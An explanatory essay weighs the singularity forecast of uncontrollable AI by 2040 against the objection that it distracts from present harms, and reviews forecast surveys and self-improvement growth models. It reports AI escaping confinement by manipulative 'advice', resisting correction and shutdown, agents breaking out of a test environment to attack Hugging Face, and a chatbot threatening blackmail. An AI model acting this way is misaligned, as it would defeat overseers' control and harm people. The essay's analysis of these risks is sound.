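# Could AI become uncontrollable by 2040, and does the question distract from present harms?

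## The two claims and the terms they use

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) comes too fast for humans to predict or control. Some researchers expect it within decades and fear for the human species. Others say such talk distracts from the harm AI already does. *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, a Popular Science article by the science writer Rahul Rao, covers both views. UC Irvine's news archive (2023) lists it under June 12, 2023. At the time, some researchers were calling for a six-month pause in work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

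Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued the alarming view to Rao. He said that once machines do the science and engineering, progress becomes too quick for people to keep up. He thinks that nobody will ever reliably predict what a human-level AI can do, that nobody can reliably control it without such predictions, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. He backed the halt but thought no length of pause would be enough: "The only way to win is not to do it."

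Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, objected to where the effort goes, but did not tell Rao that this forecast was false. He feels that resources going to human-level AI and its long-term effects are "taking away from the problems that actually matter". Rao's examples of such problems are racist, sexist and false output, clashes with copyright and privacy law, and layoffs that some analysts blame on AI. Singh also complained that the central terms have no consistent definition, which makes them hard to study empirically.

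### Where the idea comes from

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good explained how machines might outstrip people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

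Good concluded that people would have nothing left to invent after the first such machine, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument gives a reason to expect a next generation of machines, but does not show how soon each generation would follow the last.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the loss of control and popularized the word "singularity". He took the word from John von Neumann, who had spoken of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, but Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Such intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation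 of still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. Existing models of the world would stop working, and from the human point of view the change would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

Vinge had an argument for that last phrase. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or binding them with rules. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely, within some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free them. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. He accepted that the singularity might never happen. If the brain's computing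 power exceeds 1993 hardware's by as much as ten orders of magnitude, hardware progress might level off before anything "woke up".

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), but his version differs from Vinge's and Good's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, where Vinge expects prediction to fail. Kurzweil's steady trend also lacks the sudden upswing that Good described. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the term even more loosely in July 2026, when he said that "we are now in the singularity" while describing one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is different from the break Vinge meant, so Singh's complaint about definitions has some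 merit.

### The terms, and how they come apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. The exact threshold varies. Rao wrote of "any intellectual task", while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, requires only "all or almost all cognitive tasks". The research group AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The difference affects predictions of when each will arrive, because a machine that could do anything an office worker does, but at ten times the wage, might count as AGI but not as HLMI.

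*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Vinge had already distinguished a weak form, a human-like mind running a million times faster, from a strong form, a mind of a better kind. Speed alone may not be enough to produce the strong form. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

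None of these guarantees a singularity. AGI could arrive and stay near the human level for a long time if further improvements were hard to find. A singularity could also come without AGI. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain, and that the human-computer route was probably easier than pure AI.

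A system's capability also doesn't determine whether people can control it. A chess engine plays far better than any human, yet it stops when its user closes the program. A computer worm with almost no intelligence can spread beyond its author's reach. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises Anthony Aguirre's account, which places the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The chess engine is intelligent in one narrow field but lacks autonomy and generality.

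Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very costly or impossible. Other definitions require less. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and places a chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards at the trivial end.

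In July 2026 AI agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. About a week later, OpenAI worked out that the agents were probably its own and moved to contain them. The agents were out of control in the everyday sense, but not under the stricter definition, because OpenAI could still act against them. The forecast of a runaway AI relies on the stricter definition, so evidence that AI is out of control in the everyday sense does not establish it.

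Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. They also cite an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Both systems were misaligned, but nobody lost control of either in the strict sense.

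*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humans can lose control of AI in many ways besides misalignment. Someone might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, in which case the system does what that person intended. Or people might hand over so many decisions that their oversight has little effect, even if no system resists them.

Existential risk has a narrow and a broad sense. Swoboda and colleagues restrict it to human extinction, because most of the AI debate is about extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia. The broad sense, which covers human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, fits the singularity debate better. If people permanently lost control of AI, they might survive but remain marginal for good, an outcome that *AI Loss of Control Incident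 Management* (2026) considers. Extinction could also happen without any loss of control over AI, for example if a malicious group used an obedient system to design a pathogen.

A present harm is damage that AI systems, or the companies building them, already do to identifiable people. A harm of any severity counts if there is evidence that it has already happened. It doesn't have to involve misalignment. An author whose books a company copied without permission to train a model has a grievance even if the model works as its developers intended. A failure of control can also be a present harm if it has a real victim, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

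### The forecast as an argument

Yampolskiy and Vinge each give parts of the first argument. Its full popular form has five premises:

1. Human-level AI arrives by about 2040.
2. It then improves itself rapidly, until it far exceeds human intelligence.
3. Humans cannot control the result.
4. The outcome is catastrophic.
5. The danger therefore deserves priority now.

*Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* (Scientific American, 2023) says in its subheading that AI's rapid self-improvement threatens human control and so puts humanity at great risk. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

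Stated this briefly, the argument doesn't explain why great intelligence would lead to disaster, since a very intelligent machine might be harmless or helpful. Swoboda and colleagues set out the explanation its defenders give. People find it hard to specify what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, gather resources and protect its goal from change, because it achieves nothing once it is switched off. So when people notice that the machine is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists. If it has become superintelligent by then, it can foresee and defeat their attempts.

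The steps build on one another, so the chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(arrival by 2040) × P(rapid self-improvement) × P(no control) × P(catastrophe)

For illustration, assigning a probability of 80% to each of the four steps gives a product of about 41%, and assigning 50% to each gives about 6%. Someone can therefore easily find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. But the product covers only one route to disaster. If human-level AI arrives in 2060, the 2040 date will be wrong, but the danger may remain. Humans could also lose control of a system that never improved itself, and Yampolskiy's reasoning about unpredictability does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

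The claim about priority differs from the four before it, which are forecasts. Forecasts alone don't determine what people should do first. Someone could accept all four and still think that nothing useful can be done until the machines exist. Yampolskiy goes further than asking for priority, since he wants nobody to build the machines.

### The rival argument

Singh's objection, spelled out, has four premises:

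1. Present harms are real.
2. Attention and resources are limited.
3. Talk of extinction consumes them.
4. The forecast is too uncertain to justify that.

Two arguments support the conclusion that people should talk less about extinction and deal with present harms first. The distraction argument is the empirical claim that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. The priority argument is the normative claim that society should address one class of risk before the other. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made both in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said that putting all the focus on it takes attention from what is important now. Either statement could be true without the other. Talk of extinction might take attention from privacy enforcement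 even if the extinction forecast were sound, and a badly founded forecast might not take attention from anything.

Critics also disagree about how the crowding out happens. Swoboda and colleagues collect four mechanisms from the popular debate: talk of future risks feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they press for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not yet exist. Some of these would do damage even if attention were unlimited. For example, a company that uses talk of the future to escape regulation would still harm people today.

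The two sides have nothing to dispute about present harms. The forecast contains no premise about them, so Yampolskiy could accept Rao's whole list without weakening his case. Both sides can even point to automation replacing workers. Vinge predicted that it would take higher and higher-level jobs and saw this as a symptom of the approaching singularity, while Rao lists layoffs among the harms AI may already be causing. Nor do the two sides divide cleanly over how likely the forecast is, because a person can think catastrophe unlikely and still want work on it first, given what is at stake. They conflict over research grants and legislators' time, and only where work on one problem takes resources from work on the other.

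## Where the date 2040 comes from

The forecast's first premise is that human-level AI will arrive in about 2040. No major survey gives that year as a deadline. The date comes partly from a press error and partly from real estimates that fall loosely around it.

The error can be traced to Live Science, which reported in *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* that a 2023 survey of 2,778 scientists "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest". In that survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not AGI, and arrived at a 50% chance by 2047. The wrong year matters less than the words "at the latest", because the survey result leaves a 50% chance that HLMI comes after 2047 or never.

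Live Science may have taken 2040 from another figure in the same article, a range of 2040 to 2061 for the year when the chance of human-level AI reaches 50%. That range came from AIMultiple, a research firm that collects other people's predictions.

### What AIMultiple pools

The AIMultiple edition that Live Science used covered about 8,600 predictions, including ten surveys of 5,288 researchers and experts. By the edition of 9 November 2026, the total was 10,000, and Dilmegani, in *AGI/Singularity*, expected AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. This earlier date mostly does not reflect a shift of ten or twenty years in expert forecasts. Dilmegani still reports that most surveys put the date by which AGI is 50% likely between 2047 and 2061, so the early end of the survey range is now later than in the older edition. His headline forecast is closer to those of prediction markets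 and company heads, which he puts at 2026 to 2035. He notes that entrepreneurs are more optimistic than researchers and that they benefit from interest in AI.

To draw his timeline, Dilmegani sorts the predictions into surveys, individual forecasts and prediction markets, and takes a weighted average for each year within each group. But the predictions are about different events, so an average of them is not a forecast of any one event. A 2018 survey asked when AI could do 99% of paid tasks as well as an average person. A 2019 survey asked about beating the median worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, bet on a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Traders on Kalshi bet on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI. Dilmegani treats "singularity" as another name for AGI, so he also includes Kurzweil's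 prediction that the singularity will come in 2045.

The pool is still useful as a catalogue, and several people in it chose 2040. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used the growth in computing power used to train AI to estimate a 50% chance of AI with human-like capabilities by then. Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, also mentioned 2040 but stressed how hard the date was to estimate. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, experts thought AGI would probably emerge between 2040 and 2050. So people were citing the date long before ChatGPT, but as a midpoint or a guess.

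### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. In 2024 it invited 19,874 people and 2,052 (10%) replied, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the newest figures predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

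The main question asks when HLMI, which covers every task, will be possible. It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. It also tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption. The year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50% has moved as follows:

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI by |
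|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

These years are when the average of all respondents' forecasts reaches 50%, so they are not a typical respondent's answer. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then average the curves. Individual curves differ widely. In 2023 the average chance of HLMI by 2027 was 10%. Many respondents must therefore have thought it could come very soon, and many others that it was far off.

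The largest jump, from 2059 to 2047, came in the year after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts also added four publication venues that year, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from the change. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. If respondents had based their HLMI date on views about particular tasks, it would probably have moved by a more similar amount. The 12-year jump looks more like a change in their general impression of AI.

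#### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asks other respondents when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 round, their 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for every task. In 2023, the dates were 2116 for every occupation and 2047 for every task.

The two questions describe almost the same event. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do the surgeon's job. AI Impacts randomly gives some respondents the task question and others the occupation question, so a difference in who answered can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what does, but they suggest some possibilities. The occupation question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a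 job that machines will take over last. Thinking through concrete cases may make people more cautious. Respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may imagine employers adopting the machines despite the instruction not to. Only the task question tells them to assume that science continues without disruption.

A smaller change in wording also affects the date. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, respondents who had to name years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who had to give probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two. So one version of the 2023 question did produce a date of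 2040, though still as the year when the chance reaches 50%. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. The answers still have some value. AI Impacts has used almost identical questions each time, so the change from 2061 to 2042 is better evidence than either date alone. But because of the framing effects, anyone who quotes 2042 should also quote 2098.

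#### Who answers

With response rates of 10% and 15%, the people who reply could differ from those who don't. To guard against this, according to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts writes to researchers individually, pays them to take part, and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 it looked up details of non-respondents and found that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to answer. Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so having too few of them makes the average date a little too late. According to Portfolio, the sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. Their staff's views would be useful because they see unreleased systems, but they also work for firms that profit from high expectations.

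AI Impacts asks readers to treat the results as rough estimates. AI researchers know the technology, but most have no training in forecasting. Still, the surveys show that people who publish AI research commonly expect a date around the middle of the century or sooner.

### Other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same people. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, had 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public.

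LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

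In most respects this is an easier target than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the worker. The LEAP experts still gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, so differences in definition can't explain all the disagreement. The two groups contain different people, and LEAP's question also requires the panel to recognise AGI when it comes.

People often misunderstand that last condition. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported, from a different question, a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would say that such progress best matched events. After readers objected, it changed the wording to match the question, as a commenter noted under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 80% for AGI is a true probability, but it is the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

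LEAP's panelists also forecast AI's impact by 2040, though not its intelligence. They place AI on a scale of technologies that the statistician Nate Silver devised. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% as much as agriculture, and 11% as much as the rise of humans. A runaway singularity would presumably belong in the last group. The experts' expectations had risen only slightly since mid-2025.

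Forecasts on the site Metaculus are much earlier. According to Dilmegani, as of August 2026 its users expected a "weakly general" AI system to be publicly announced in 2028 and the first "general AI system" in 2033. About 1,900 people had answered the second question. Kurzweil has long predicted that machines will match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity will occur in 2045.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count AI as a superhuman AI researcher once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November 2026, they forecast that AI would probably reach this point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI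 that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Time of forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |
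| LEAP experts, via Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, by agreement of most panelists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Metaculus, via Dilmegani | The first "general AI system", publicly announced | August 2026 | 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best humans | November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
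| Kurzweil | Machines that match human intelligence | 2005, repeated in 2024 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2005, repeated in 2024 | 2045 |

The AI Futures Project also gave people a newer reason to associate 2040 with superintelligence when it published a scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A". *AI 2040* calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the title looks like a forecast, particularly since the group's earlier scenario was called "AI 2027". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their action, it would have arrived in 2030. The title is not evidence for the 2040 forecast, because 2040 is the date until which the group would like governments to delay superintelligence.

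### What the medians imply for 2040

The premise depends on the probability that human-level AI arrives by 2040, but most of these sources give medians for other years. Some arithmetic on those medians gives a rough estimate for 2040.

In the latest AI Impacts round, the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2042. By 2040 it must therefore be somewhat under 50%. For the 2023 round there are two points to work with, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. On a straight line between them, the chance by 2040 is about 36%:

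10% + 40% × (13 ÷ 20) = 36%

The same method gives a much lower figure for the occupation question. In 2023 respondents put the chance at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 12% by 2040, compared with roughly one in three for the same survey's task question. A straight line is only a rough approximation of the real curve, but the contrast between the two questions doesn't depend on it.

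LEAP's median of 2050 needs more care because it applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance. They also gave a 25% chance, on the same condition, that it would happen by 2039. The overall chances are therefore:

By 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%

By 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%

The overall chance by 2040 is perhaps 22%, and it doesn't pass 50% until some time in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they multiply the medians of two separate answers, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Reading "median 2050" as an even chance by 2050 leaves out the 20% who, in effect, expect no agreement this century.

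Other forecasters are more confident. According to Dilmegani, Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, estimated in January 2026 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, which puts its figure for 2040 just under half. A Metaculus date of 2033 implies a chance above half by 2040, and the AI Futures dates imply a much higher one, unless governments or companies slow AI development. Human-level AI by 2040 is therefore a reasonable forecast, but none of the surveys supports treating it as settled. Informed people put the chance anywhere from about one in five to well over one in two.

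### How good earlier forecasts were

Predicted dates for human-level machines have often been too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but 2023 ended without it. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

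In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that more than a third of the forecasts they examined put AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster was writing, and that experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs. They also tested a popular explanation for such dates, that forecasters place a technology they hope to see just inside their own expected lifetimes. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no sign of the pattern.

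The 2024 survey's date of 2042 is 18 years ahead, which fits the habit of predicting AI in about twenty years uncomfortably well. But respondents to the AI Impacts surveys put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and only 18 years away in 2024. If they had always predicted it in about twenty years, their date would have moved later by a year every year.

Some recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in the best mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. If the proof holds up, the survey's estimate was more than two decades too late, although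 a proof with a human co-author may not count as AI solving the problem alone.

LEAP's panelists have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. They forecast results on a test by METR, a research organisation, that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person needs for them. When the April 2026 survey wave began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR posted a result of 3.1 hours.

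Forecasters don't always underestimate, though. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made predictions for 2025 in an AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, but expected too little growth in AI companies' revenue and too much public interest in AI. Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* includes two views of the older AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues argued that the 2016 round did a "fairly good job" of predicting milestones, and Émile Torres, a critic of existential-risk research, replied that many AI experts lack a good track record.

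The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how quickly even specialists change their minds. When the group published "AI 2027" in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, partly because METR's results had improved faster than expected. By November, Eli Lifland, another member, had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

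The group deserves credit for publishing its revisions and the reasons for them. Still, a forecast that can move by three years after one report is fragile. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz took the same evidence seriously but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half, and he worried that some people were overreacting.

The recent misses are a good reason to expect human-level AI earlier than the surveys suggest, but it is hard to know how much earlier, because success on a test may not carry over to a whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that within five or ten years there would be no need for radiologists. Ten years later, hospitals still need thousands of them. The gap between 2042 and 2098 may partly reflect the same difficulty. Researchers who have just thought about what surgeons and truck drivers do all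 day seem to expect the last parts of these jobs to take a very long time to automate.

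## Whether human-level AI would improve itself at a runaway pace

The forecast's second premise is that human-level AI would improve itself rapidly until it far exceeded human intelligence. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not establish how fast this would happen. If each improvement is harder to make than the last, self-improvement can continue indefinitely without reaching a runaway pace.

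People often call all of this "recursive self-improvement", which blurs the difference. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even to cases where humans do almost all the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out. An AI company could truthfully report recursive self-improvement even if its progress was not explosive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even though the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. The forecast needs something like this. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee it, because machines could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress.

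### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument into its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

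1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He keeps the definition narrow because the argument would be trivially true if defeaters included anything that might prevent a singularity. Under his definition, the argument would be wrong if machines tried to design better machines and couldn't.

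He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. For the second, he points out that people can usually extend the methods they use to build software. If a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, engineers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Brain emulation is an exception, because making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent.

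The argument depends most on its third premise. If people build an AI+ that exceeds them by some margin, it will be a better designer than they are, so it can build a system that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and so on until the machines are superintelligent. This works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption. He also shows how it could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would be more intelligent than the one before, but the series would level off about 21% above where it began.

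Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow than to shrink. He cites Alan Turing, who he says was only a little better at design than an average person, yet designed a computer when the average person designs nothing important. Even if the gains did shrink, he adds, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects.

His conclusion is weaker than the popular forecast on timing. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. His reasoning about generations gives no timescale, so he gets one by assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. A person could accept the whole argument and still expect the progression to superintelligence to take forty years.

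### Better researchers and harder ideas

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects the proportionality thesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only how fast they would improve after that. He argues that the Turing example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. He adds that the example wrongly equates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

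Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machines would meet the same difficulty because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

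He is probably right that the difficulty would remain. But chip designers in 2014 were not eighteen times better at research than those in 1971, whereas each generation of a self-improving system would be a better researcher than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger, and a simple growth model can express this.

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. Once AI does the research, let S grow at the rate

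a · S^k

where a sets the starting pace. The exponent k is the gain from having better researchers minus the rising difficulty of new ideas. If k is above zero, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and growth accelerates without limit. If k is exactly zero, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes equally long. If k is below zero, growth slows down.

In this model each doubling of S takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes 12 months. At k = 0.2 each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the times add up to a finite total:

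12 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 93 months, or about 7.7 years

By then the software would have doubled infinitely many times. No real system can do that, so the model must break down before that date. At k = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the doublings continue indefinitely.

| k | Second doubling | 32-fold improvement | 1,024-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
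| 0 | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 6.7 years | 20.2 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. After two doublings, only about three months separate the fastest from the slowest, so an observer two years into the process might not know which case applied. Progress would continue even with a negative k. Software that improved a thousandfold in twenty years could still change the world, though people would have more time to react.

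The best-known runaway scenarios assume much larger values of k. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and, later, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "speed explosion", in which computers work on making computers faster. In this scenario, where k is 1, the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the series ends after four years. Thorstad reports a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A k of about 0.8 would give the same figures.

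Historical estimates point the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors that, in the terms used here, puts k well below zero. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below zero unless some further feedback loop adds to it. But these figures come from research done by humans, so they mainly measure how fast ideas get harder to find. They can't show how much AI systems would improve as researchers.

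Even a positive k might not last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve of this kind to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He argues that a runaway requires rapid growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and that a few years of acceleration are poor evidence that it will.

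### Computing power and other limits

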